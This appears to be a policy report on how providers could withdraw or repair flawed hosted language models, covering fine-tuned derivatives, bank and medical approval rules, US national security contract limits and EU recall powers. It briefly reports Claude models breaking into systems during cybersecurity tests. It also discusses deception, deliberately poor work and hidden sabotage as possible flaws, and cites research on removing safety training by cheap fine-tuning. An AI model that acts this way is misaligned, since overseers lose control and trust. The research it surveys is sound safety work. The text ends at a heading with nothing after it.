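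Researchers have looked for ways to move an adapter to a new base model without retraining it. The quickest is to attach the old adapter unchanged, as a method called PortLLM does. This can work only if the new base has matrices of the same shape. *ReLoRA* tested this by taking adapters trained on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and attaching them to several later versions derived from that model. Every later version did worse with the old adapter than the original model had, and the size of the drop depended on how the base had changed.

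This result suggests a way to make a withdrawal less disruptive. If a provider can repair a flaw with a small change *R* to the old weights, a customer's fine-tuned model would become

*W* + *R* + *BA*

The adapter would be applied to nearly the same model it was trained on, so it might need only a short round of extra training, whereas a completely new base would need a new adapter. The provider would still have to test the combination, since even a small *R* could interfere with the customer's training.

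*Cross-LoRA* tries to move adapters between models that differ more. It breaks down both models' weights into their most important patterns, matches those patterns, and uses the match to translate the adapter. It needs no training data, but it needs both models' weights. Customers of OpenAI or Google don't have those, so the provider would have to move the adapter for them.

Work on image generators suggests that some fine-tunes can be moved to a replacement model. *LoRA-X* (2025) transferred adapters for particular visual styles from Stable Diffusion models to smaller or more efficient related models without further training, and the new models produced pictures in the same style. Fine-tunes that output data may need a more exact transfer, because a slightly different format can break a customer's program, while a slightly different picture may still be acceptable. The models were also closely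 related, and a provider may want to replace a flawed model with one that is less closely related.

In *Heirloom*, the new model instead learns from the old personalised one, so nobody has to keep the original labelled data. In a planned retirement, this could help customers who have lost that data. But if the old model is flawed, it has to keep running until the new one is trained, and the new one may learn the flaw along with the customer's preferences. A provider could reduce that risk by running the old model only in a closed setting and checking its answers before using them for training.

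### Whether the flaw survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning might remove a flaw in the base model, leave it in place or make it worse. Most customers fine-tune for their own purposes, such as a house style, rather than to correct the base model. The evidence suggests that fine-tuned models usually keep the base model's weaknesses and often add to them.

*One Leak Away* (Tan and Wen, 2025) found that jailbreaks developed against a base model worked best on models fine-tuned from that base. A provider that learns of a jailbreak that works on the base model should therefore assume that the fine-tuned versions are vulnerable too.

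*NeST* (2026) compared ten fine-tuned models with their bases and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of jailbreak attempts that work. The rate averaged 44.5% for the bases and 53.8% for the fine-tuned models, so most of the weakness was already in the base. Replacing a vulnerable base would therefore matter more than changing how customers fine-tune it.

Fine-tuning can do far more damage than this when someone intends it to. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Lermen and Rogers-Smith used a form of LoRA to train Llama 2 and Mixtral models on harmful examples. The training reduced the models' refusal rate for unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), removing safety training takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars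 of computing.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. The 2025 study cites an experiment in which training Llama 2 on grade-school maths problems made the model less safe. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that such training rewards a model for doing the task but not for keeping its safety behaviour. A provider can check customers' training data for harmful examples, but that check would not catch a set of maths problems.

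Most of these experiments concern refusals and jailbreaks. They provide less evidence about flaws such as deception or deliberately poor work, which may be harder to measure even in the base model. A customer's fine-tuning could hide such a flaw without removing it, for example by teaching the model to answer in a short fixed format where the flaw would be hard to see. It is safest to assume that a fine-tuned model has the flaw until someone has tested it.

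### Testing a fix on models the provider has never evaluated

The results of a provider's pre-release tests on a base model don't carry over to the versions customers fine-tune later. The 2026 survey recommends repeating safety tests with the same set of prompts after every fine-tuning job or adapter update. It also notes that there is no reliable way to certify that a safe model remains safe after fine-tuning or distillation.

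A provider that hosts the fine-tuned models could repair them directly. *NeST* first identified the parts of the base model most involved in safety, then found the same parts in each fine-tuned version and briefly trained them. The average attack success rate across ten fine-tuned models fell from 53.8% to 0.8%, well below the rate for the original base models. The provider could therefore reuse much of its work on the base model, but it would still have to train each fine-tuned model separately.

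A low attack success rate doesn't show that a repaired model is still useful to the customer, because a model that refuses everything would score 0%. The provider can test for safety, but often only the customer knows whether the model still does its job. The repair would also change the pinned model's weights, so the customer needs a chance to test the new version first. In the meantime, a filter around the model can limit the harm if it can recognise the flaw.

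*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a repair that needs no training and can be added to a model after fine-tuning. Such a repair might have to reach many copies. The paper's survey found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that were labelled as derivatives of four small base models with downloadable weights. The researchers studied mostly three or four derivatives per base, chosen partly for how well they were documented. Some developers had deliberately trained their versions to stop refusing requests and would have no reason to install a safety repair.

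Testing a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a provider hosts 2,700 fine-tuned versions of a flawed model, applies the same repair to all of them and tests 16 chosen at random. If all 16 pass, the provider can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 17% of the 2,700, or some 460 models, would fail, because 0.83<sup>16</sup> is about 0.05. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to test about 300 models without finding a failure. Both figures assume that the test never misses the flaw.

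The provider can improve on testing a random sample by starting with the models that get the most traffic or do the most dangerous work. Judging by Microsoft's figures, a few hundred customers may account for most of the use of a fine-tuned model family, so testing every active model could be feasible. On a partner-operated platform, the reseller would have to run the tests or give the provider access.

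If the flaw is too dangerous to leave in place during testing, the provider can switch off all the fine-tuned models along with the base model and restore each one after it passes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that a provider can revoke models fine-tuned through its own service. Customers would temporarily lose their service but keep their adapters, and those whose models passed would not have to retrain them.

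## Banks and other regulated firms that must approve a model change

Banks are the best-documented example of customers that can't use a replacement model until their own reviewers approve it. They have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan or to estimate how much they could lose in a crisis. A mistake in such a model can cost a lot before anyone notices, so banks follow a set of practices called model risk management.

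A bank keeps an inventory of its models, listing each one's purpose and limitations. Before the bank uses a model, people who did not build it check whether it works, a step called validation. The bank then monitors the results, and someone with authority must approve any important change. US regulators call the underlying principle "effective challenge", meaning that the reviewers have enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed.

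A bank's internal approval rules do not let it stop a provider from withdrawing a model. If Anthropic retires a snapshot on its own platform, the bank's requests to it fail that day, even if the bank has not approved a replacement. The approval process delays a withdrawal only if the provider or reseller agrees to wait, for example by postponing the date or selling the bank private access to the old model.

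### The rules in force in December 2026

US regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk management on 17 April 2026, so many descriptions of it are out of date. The old guidance, from 2011, was called SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve and OCC 2011-12 at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. These two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) (SR 26-2).

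The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider both new and quickly changing. The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

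A language model that summarises customer complaints therefore falls outside the main US guidance on model risk. The agencies leave each bank to choose suitable controls for it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use generative AI. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks still have to deal with the risks in the meantime.

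On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework that its examiners may use when reviewing a bank's generative or agentic AI. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, but it also covers ordinary language models. The framework creates no new requirements for banks (law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026), but it gives them a good idea of what examiners may ask.

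A hosted model is also a supplier's service. US agencies issued separate guidance on suppliers in June 2023, and Tyche Consulting, which advises financial firms, says this guidance still applies to models that a bank rents.

British rules define a model more broadly than the US guidance, which requires a model to produce "quantitative estimates". *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) requires only "output", which could include a written summary. It was issued by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, and covers all models that inform business decisions, including suppliers' models, regardless of technology. But it applies only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It took effect on 17 May 2024. In November 2026, the PRA's online rulebook carried a notice that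 the regulator had since updated the statement, so firms should check the Bank of England's site for the latest wording.

Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, has a new version of its Guideline E-23 that explicitly covers AI, but it doesn't take effect until 1 May 2027. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers technology and its suppliers rather than models, and unlike the US guidance, it is binding law.

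| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Do they cover a hosted language model? |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance (SR 26-2) | Current since 17 April 2026, not enforceable | No |
| OCC framework for examiners | Issued 4 November 2026, no new requirements | Yes |
| US guidance on suppliers | Issued June 2023, still current | Yes, as a supplier's service |
| UK SS1/23 | In effect since 17 May 2024 for banks with approved internal models | Yes, if it counts as a model that informs business decisions |
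| Canada's new Guideline E-23 | Takes effect 1 May 2027 | Yes |
| EU's DORA | Binding since 17 January 2025 | Yes, as a technology service |

### Whether the rules make firms pin

No rule in the table requires a bank to pin a snapshot, although people often explain pinning in banks by saying that regulators demand it. The closest the rules come is an expectation that a bank validates a model before using it and tracks changes, which is hard if the model can change without warning. A bank that used OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` and wanted to validate every snapshot would have had to do so three times between August and November 2026, each time after the new snapshot was already answering its customers.

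Pinning is an obvious way to avoid this, but regulators also leave room for monitoring instead. The OCC framework mentions "continuously updated models" and suggests that a bank base the frequency and thoroughness of its checks on how fast a system changes. A bank could therefore use an alias for low-risk work if it monitored the answers closely enough. For a model that helps decide who gets a loan, monitoring would be a poor substitute for testing in advance, because a bad change would affect real applicants before the bank could detect it.

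Firms and their advisers tend to read more into the rules than the texts contain. *SR 11-7 in the Age of AI* (2026), by RiskTemplate, a seller of compliance templates, recommends reviewing a language model whenever its version changes. The advice is sensible, but SR 11-7 was written before such models existed and does not mention them. A more recent playbook by judeper, in *SR 26-2 / OCC Bulletin 2026-13*, still treats SR 11-7 as the applicable standard for generative AI until regulators issue something new, although the agencies have withdrawn it for every kind of model.

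These readings are understandable. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers relied heavily on the old guidance, which called for validation of material changes and a review of each model at least once a year. Banks hired people and set up committees on that basis, and the committees remained after the guidance changed in April. A bank employee who tells a provider "our regulator won't let us switch yet" may therefore be describing the bank's own policy. A provider that wants to speed up a withdrawal should ask which rule the customer means, because a bank can change its own policy much faster than a regulator can change a rule.

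### When a new version counts as a material change

The regulators' texts don't settle whether a bank must treat a provider's new snapshot as a material change to its own model. That depends partly on what the bank lists in its inventory. If the entry is "Claude Sonnet 4.5", the new snapshot is a different model. If the entry is "complaint summariser", made up of a prompt, a language model and checks on the answer, the new snapshot replaces one part of it.

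The second description is more useful because any harm to a customer would come from the whole system, but it shouldn't make the change look small. The language model handles most of the task in such a system, and Yu and colleagues found in grading tests that a newer model can do worse with the same prompt.

The amount of checking a model change needs depends on what the system does. The Federal Reserve judges a model's importance by its exposure (how much business depends on its output) and its purpose. The OCC similarly gives the example of a simple agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The same new snapshot could therefore be a material change to a bank's payment agent and a minor one to its drafting tool.

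Some changes can matter just as much even when the model keeps the same name. If a provider adds a strict safety classifier, a fraud team that pastes criminals' messages into the model may start to get refusals. Routine monitoring of refusals would catch this, but a review triggered only by a new version number would not, because the weights are still the ones the bank validated.

A bank may also depend on a snapshot without knowing it. CIMCON, which sells model risk software, points out that a supplier's AI tool may run on another company's model, and that most banks' supplier checks don't cover that other company's model. The supplier could change the underlying model without the bank's reviewers knowing. In an emergency, the bank wouldn't know that a warning about the model applied to its own software.

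### From retirement notice to release

When a provider announces that it will retire a snapshot, a large bank is likely to go through roughly these steps.

1. **Impact assessment.** Staff look up every system that uses the snapshot and decide how serious an error in each would be. One snapshot can sit behind dozens of systems, so a single notice may set off dozens of reviews at once.
2. **Retesting.** The team that owns each system runs its tests on the replacement and rewrites prompts that fail.
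3. **Validation.** Independent reviewers repeat or examine those tests. The provider won't give them its training data or code, so they have to rely mainly on the model's answers and on comparisons with other models.
4. **Approval.** A manager or committee accepts the change, perhaps with conditions such as human review of some answers.
5. **Release.** Engineers make the change at a time when the bank allows new software to go live. Many firms forbid changes at busy times such as the end of the year.

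There are no good public figures for how many weeks a bank spends on each of these steps, and the US guidance doesn't set a time limit for any of them. The nearest evidence comes from Tursio and Verint, which are not banks. Tripathi and colleagues at Tursio needed a couple of weeks for the second step alone. Neither they nor Casey and colleagues at Verint reported how long independent approval took.

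It is still possible to work out how much the approval step could matter. Suppose a bank needs *w* days of testing and validation before a committee can decide, and *r* days afterwards to release the change. The committee meets every *c* days, and the provider gives *n* days' notice on a date unrelated to the committee's calendar. The probability that the committee meets in time is

(*n* − *w* − *r*) / *c*

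with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The table assumes four weeks of testing and validation and one week for release.

| Notice | Example | Committee meets every three months | Committee meets every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% |
| 60 days | Anthropic's minimum | 27% | 83% |
| 92 days | GPT-4o on OpenAI's API | 63% | 100% |
| 183 days | GPT-5 on OpenAI's API | 100% | 100% |

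If its committee meets quarterly, the bank would have a 27% chance of meeting Anthropic's 60-day deadline, even though the work takes only five weeks. Halving the time for testing and validation would raise that chance to 43%. Letting one senior person approve the change between meetings would raise it to 100%.

Regulators do not require a committee to approve every model change. The Federal Reserve considers the rigour of a validation more important than how the bank organises its reviewers. In Britain, the PRA's *Overview of the principles* refers to the "individual or body" that approves a model. Some banks will still want a committee for their most important models, and they could agree in advance on when to call an extra meeting.

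### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

A company that sells medical software in the United States faces a stricter version of the same problem, because a regulator, as well as the company's own staff, may have to approve the change. If a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, the maker usually needs a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For the most common route, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. Anthropic's minimum notice period would end before then.

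Congress created a way around this in December 2022 by letting a maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device passes the tests.

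A maker whose device relies on a hosted language model could try to use such a plan to replace the model quickly. The maker would have to specify the test cases, the minimum accuracy and what happens if the new model fails. But the FDA wants the planned changes to be specific, and a maker can't describe a model that its provider hasn't released yet. A plan to switch to a particular existing model would be easier to defend than a plan to accept whatever model the provider releases next. That existing model is also what the maker would need in an emergency.

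Banks can adopt this method without anyone's permission. A bank's reviewers could approve a test and a passing score when they approve the original model. When the provider retires the snapshot, the team would run the test on the replacement and switch if it passed. The committee would only have to handle failures.

### Rules that help a firm stop using a model

The same regulators also want banks to be able to switch a system off, which makes emergency withdrawal easier. The US guidance generally expects banks to validate a model before first using it, but it allows earlier use when there is an urgent business need. An emergency shutdown by the provider would be a good example. A bank that uses a model early should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and add controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring its results more closely. The guidance doesn't formally apply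 to language models, but a bank that follows it voluntarily can follow this part too.

The OCC framework goes further for generative AI. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may document and test arrangements for its riskier systems, including how to detect and contain a failure, suspend the system and continue the work by another process. The bank may also write down before deployment when it would suspend the system. In Britain, the PRA expects firms to have procedures for limiting the damage when a model performs poorly.

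DORA has the most detailed requirements. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm needs a documented and tested plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business. The firm also has to test and approve changes to its systems, but DORA's detailed rules let it make an emergency change first and assess and approve it afterwards.

DORA could slow the withdrawal of a flawed model because it requires contracts for important services to include a transition period, in which the supplier continues the service while the customer moves elsewhere. A European bank might argue that this obliges a provider to keep a flawed snapshot running. The provider could reply that the service is access to its models in general and that it still offers the others. The answer would depend on the contract, so providers should define the service broadly and include an exception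 for safety.

It is unclear how many banks could carry out such plans. CIMCON cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 banking professionals, published in June 2026, in which 72% named shutdown procedures or the reporting of AI failures to regulators as the area where they were least prepared. The survey suggests that many bankers see work left to do. It doesn't support CIMCON's conclusion that nearly three in four banks are not confident they could shut down a malfunctioning AI system, because it counted people rather than banks and combined two different problems, and because a bank can be well prepared even in its weakest area.

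In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that US examiners had begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations. By October, the questions included whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pushing banks to improve their recovery plans. Smaller American banks can expect similar questions. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published a guide to the questions and documents that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

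### A known flaw or an untested replacement

If a provider warns of a serious flaw, the bank can keep using the old model until the provider switches it off, move at once to a replacement it hasn't tested, or stop and do the work another way. The bank validated the old model before anyone knew about the flaw, so that approval is now weak evidence that the model is safe to use. Reviewers may overlook this because they are used to treating the untested model as the dangerous one.

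A bank's response should depend on whether the flaw affects its use of the model. For the bank that uses Claude to summarise complaints, a jailbreak that gets the model to write malware is a minor problem, since only the bank's own program sends it requests and the answers go to staff. The bank could reasonably finish its tests before changing models. If the flaw were a tendency to leave out inconvenient facts, every summary would be suspect, including those from previous months.

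Stopping the system is safest if people can take over. Suppose it handles 2,000 complaints a day and a person needs five minutes to read and summarise one. That is about 167 hours of work a day, or 24 people working seven hours each. A large bank could probably find that many staff for a week if it had planned to, but not on the morning of the shutdown. It could also let most summaries wait and have staff read only the urgent complaints.

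A short test can greatly reduce a bank's uncertainty about the replacement model. If the flawed model gets 2% of summaries seriously wrong, the bank mainly needs to know whether the new one does better. If reviewers check 149 randomly chosen summaries by the new model and find no serious mistake, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 2%, because 0.98<sup>149</sup> is just under 0.05. At ten minutes per summary, four reviewers could finish in a day. They would need a larger sample if they found a mistake. The test could easily miss a rare but disastrous error, so it is enough for a complaint summariser if staff can check its output, but not for an agent that moves money.

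The bank can avoid the choice by validating a second model before it needs one. A model from the same provider is usually easier to switch to, but it may have the same flaw or be shut down at the same time. A model from another provider avoids most of that risk but takes more work, because the bank probably has to write and test a separate prompt for it. Providers retire standby models too, so the bank has to validate a new standby regularly, even if it never uses the old one.

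## Government customers that forbid a vendor to switch a model off

US military and intelligence agencies want the power to stop a provider from switching a model off, which banks don't have. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed them to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system their people depend on.

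### What the memorandum requires

President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June. It directs agencies, so a provider has to comply only once an agency writes the rule into a contract. It covers the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role.

Agencies may enforce the rule "through contractual clauses or other means", but it bars companies from having the "capability" to disable a system, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can turn them off whatever its contract says. Read literally, the rule would exclude models that AWS or Microsoft runs for the government, and only a copy on the government's own machines would fully comply. Agencies will probably accept a contractual promise in many cases, since they must also adopt the newest commercial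 models without delay under the same memorandum.

Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with any company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors, so it can apply to a provider that sells to the Pentagon only through a cloud company or a defence contractor. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to one year if national security requires it, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The waiver lets the agency keep the supplier without giving the supplier permission to switch off a model. A single emergency shutdown would hardly count as repeated conduct, though it could still breach the contract.

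The rule against disabling a model has no deadline of its own. The nearest deadlines are 3 September 2026, for a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and 3 October, for new buying procedures and testing methods. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicted that the memorandum's principles would become contract requirements, but agencies do not appear to have published any contract wording based on the rule.

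The closest public text is *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, a draft from March, before the memorandum. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, wrote it for its own suppliers. Under the draft, the government's clause overrides any conflicting terms, even those of an AI company that is not a party to the contract. If an agency combined such a clause with a ban on disabling models, OpenAI could not use its usual safety exception to retire a government copy early.

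### What a provider could do about a dangerous flaw

The memorandum contains no exception for safety. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* interpreted it as barring a company from pulling a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns about how the military uses it. The rule applies equally to a company that objects to a military operation and one that has found a fault in its model.

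Milder measures than a shutdown may also need approval. New weights would clearly be a material modification, and a safety classifier that starts refusing requests could count as degrading the system. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency. A strict filter added in an emergency could similarly block requests from an intelligence agency that studies malware.

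The provider can still report the flaw, propose a specific measure, such as blocking one use, and offer another model. The agency itself can then switch off the flawed model. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, takes this standard to mean that a system must be "severable the moment it goes wrong" (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

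But the memorandum neither names an official who can approve a shutdown nor sets a time limit for deciding. It defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term. A provider that reports a flaw on a Friday evening might find nobody with the authority to act. As with resellers, a contract could name someone on call and set a deadline. The government could also approve shutdowns in advance under conditions listed in the contract. Advance approval would fit the rule's wording, and the FDA already uses something similar for changes to medical software.

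If the agency refuses, the provider has few options left. It can stop supplying new models, but that leaves the flawed one running. It can hope that Congress asks questions, but according to Crowell & Moring, an executive order of 20 November requires federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold from Congress any communications the administration considers privileged.

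### Government clouds and isolated networks

Government copies of a model can outlast other copies even when no rule forbids disabling them, because cloud companies run separate regions for government customers that have their own lists of models and retirement dates. In May 2026, Microsoft advised GPT-4o users on Azure Government to move to GPT-4.1 before 1 October. GPT-4.1 is due to run there until October 2027, long after OpenAI has shut it down. If someone finds a serious flaw in GPT-4.1 next summer, US government agencies will be among the last customers still using the model.

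The government date is sometimes the same as the date for Microsoft's ordinary customers, as it was for GPT-4o. The government date for GPT-5.1 is 15 May 2027, 44 days after OpenAI's own date.

Azure Government also offered few alternatives. In May, Microsoft's schedule listed only five language models there, the newest of which was GPT-5.1. If Microsoft had withdrawn GPT-5.1 that month, the agencies using it would have had to switch to models at least a year old or find another supplier.

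Isolated networks are even harder to reach. The best public description of how they work is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, versions of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security customers. After Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see the prompts. A safeguard on these copies scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't block anything.

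To repair such a copy, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon then test before anyone can use it. The court did not say how long this testing takes. Bringing in another supplier could take longer, because that supplier may need a security clearance. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting.

The June rule therefore doesn't take away any power Anthropic had on these networks. It matters more for models that agencies use on a provider's or cloud company's servers.

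### How long agencies needed to stop using Claude

The US government's attempt to stop using Anthropic's models in early 2026 gives some idea of how long a withdrawal would take if the government cooperated. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

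The court's record shows how differently agencies carried out the order.

| Agency | What it did | Time after the order |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for federal staff | Same day |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | Same day |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access to Claude | 4 days |
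| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models from its systems | About a week |
| Pentagon | Told its units on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products | 180 days allowed |

Some agencies could act quickly because they were closing access to a general-purpose assistant, which takes little more than blocking a web address, but their staff were not necessarily ready. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude and told employees on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Pentagon also had to deal with contractors' products, some of which had Claude built in.

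Officials chose the 180-day limit, which ran until about 1 September, so it is weak evidence of how long the work takes. In June, more than three months after the order, the Pentagon was still evaluating replacements for Claude in its Maven Smart System, which analyses military data. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing the trade publication Breaking Defense, listed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as candidates.

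The government was also taking steps to use Anthropic's newer technology while it tried to remove the older technology. The court cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Claude Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. Tech Jacks Solutions mentions a reported waiver for the National Security Agency but could not confirm it.

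### Two courts, two answers

Lawsuits interrupted the phase-out. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's order and one designation on 26 March, less than a month after the order. On 27 August, she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with the company, which the government admitted had no basis in law. Her ruling does not require any agency to use Claude.

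In Washington, a federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. The judges accepted that Claude posed a risk in the Pentagon's information systems, whether the Pentagon or its contractors used it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

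As a result, civilian agencies can use Claude again, while the Pentagon can keep it out of its systems. Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon has cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon cancelled them and began removing Claude after the March designation. But in the San Francisco case, the government argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not ended, and Judge Lin attributed this to her March injunction. The government's account is probably more reliable, since the government would have been the one to cancel the contracts. There is no public confirmation that the Pentagon had finished removing Claude by early December.

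### Who should be able to stop a military model

The military argues that a commander can't rely on a tool that its supplier may take away. In the memo behind the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The appeals court took this concern seriously, and Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

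This fear was unfounded for the copies the Pentagon already had. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access them, and the government did not dispute it. Government lawyers argued instead that a future version might contain hidden sabotage. Judge Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

The argument is stronger for models on a company's own servers. A week after President Trump signed the memorandum, Anthropic disabled two models for all customers to comply with a different government order. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. It also argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war. Both points are reasonable,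 but a safety researcher could accept them and still want someone to be able to stop a faulty model quickly.

The safety argument is that the provider may discover a flaw that the Pentagon's tests missed, because it sees how the model behaves in its own tests and with other customers. For example, Anthropic's own records revealed the break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests. Such behaviour would matter to the Pentagon, whose terms for Claude allowed offensive cyber operations. A unit using the model on an isolated network might be unable to discover the problem before it caused harm.

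An abrupt shutdown can also kill people if troops are relying on the model. The provider can't weigh that risk well, because it often doesn't know what the military is doing with the model. The agency does know, so it makes sense for the agency to decide when to switch the model off. But an agency also has a strong reason to play down the provider's warning during an operation. The official who decides should therefore be outside the unit that uses the model, and should have to answer the provider within a fixed time.

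A second model tested in advance would make that official's decision much easier, as it would at a bank. The memorandum already tells agencies to bring in models from several suppliers, mainly to avoid depending on one company.

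## Legal powers to order a model withdrawn

The Pentagon wants suppliers to be unable to switch a model off, but other authorities can order them to switch one off. The European Union has the most detailed such power, and the US government has used the fastest. Lawmakers designed neither power with pinned snapshots, cloud resellers or fine-tuned models in mind, so it is not always clear which copies an order would cover.

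### From information request to recall in the EU

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. Providers of the most advanced ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the dangers those models pose to society. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce these rules, which it does through its AI Office. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88*, a national regulator that finds a flaw in a model can only ask the Commission to act.

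The Commission can proceed as follows.

1. **Information request (Article 91).** The AI Office asks the provider for documents, such as its test results and risk assessments.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. A warning from the Act's scientific panel is one possible trigger.
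3. **Structured dialogue.** The AI Office can discuss the problem with the provider before it asks for access to the model, and again before it asks for changes. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter.
4. **Request for measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
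5. **Fine (Article 101).** A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let evaluators ask for the model's weights, its source code and any access that the provider's own employees have. The European Commission can also make the provider turn off logs that would show what the evaluators did.

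*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the information requests, evaluations and measures as an escalating sequence. The Commission will probably use them that way, but the law does not require it to take every step, and both dialogues are optional. As worded, the European Commission's *Article 93* sets a stricter condition for a mild measure than for a recall. To request that a provider reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". To request a withdrawal or recall, it only needs to consider this "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

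The European Commission's *Article 101* lists a provider's failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 among the grounds for a fine, along with refusing access for an evaluation. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, or 3%. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover for refusing information or access, but the Act has no such tier for these providers. The Commission cannot turn off the servers, so a provider willing to pay could keep the model running while it fought the case.

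### How fast the Commission could act

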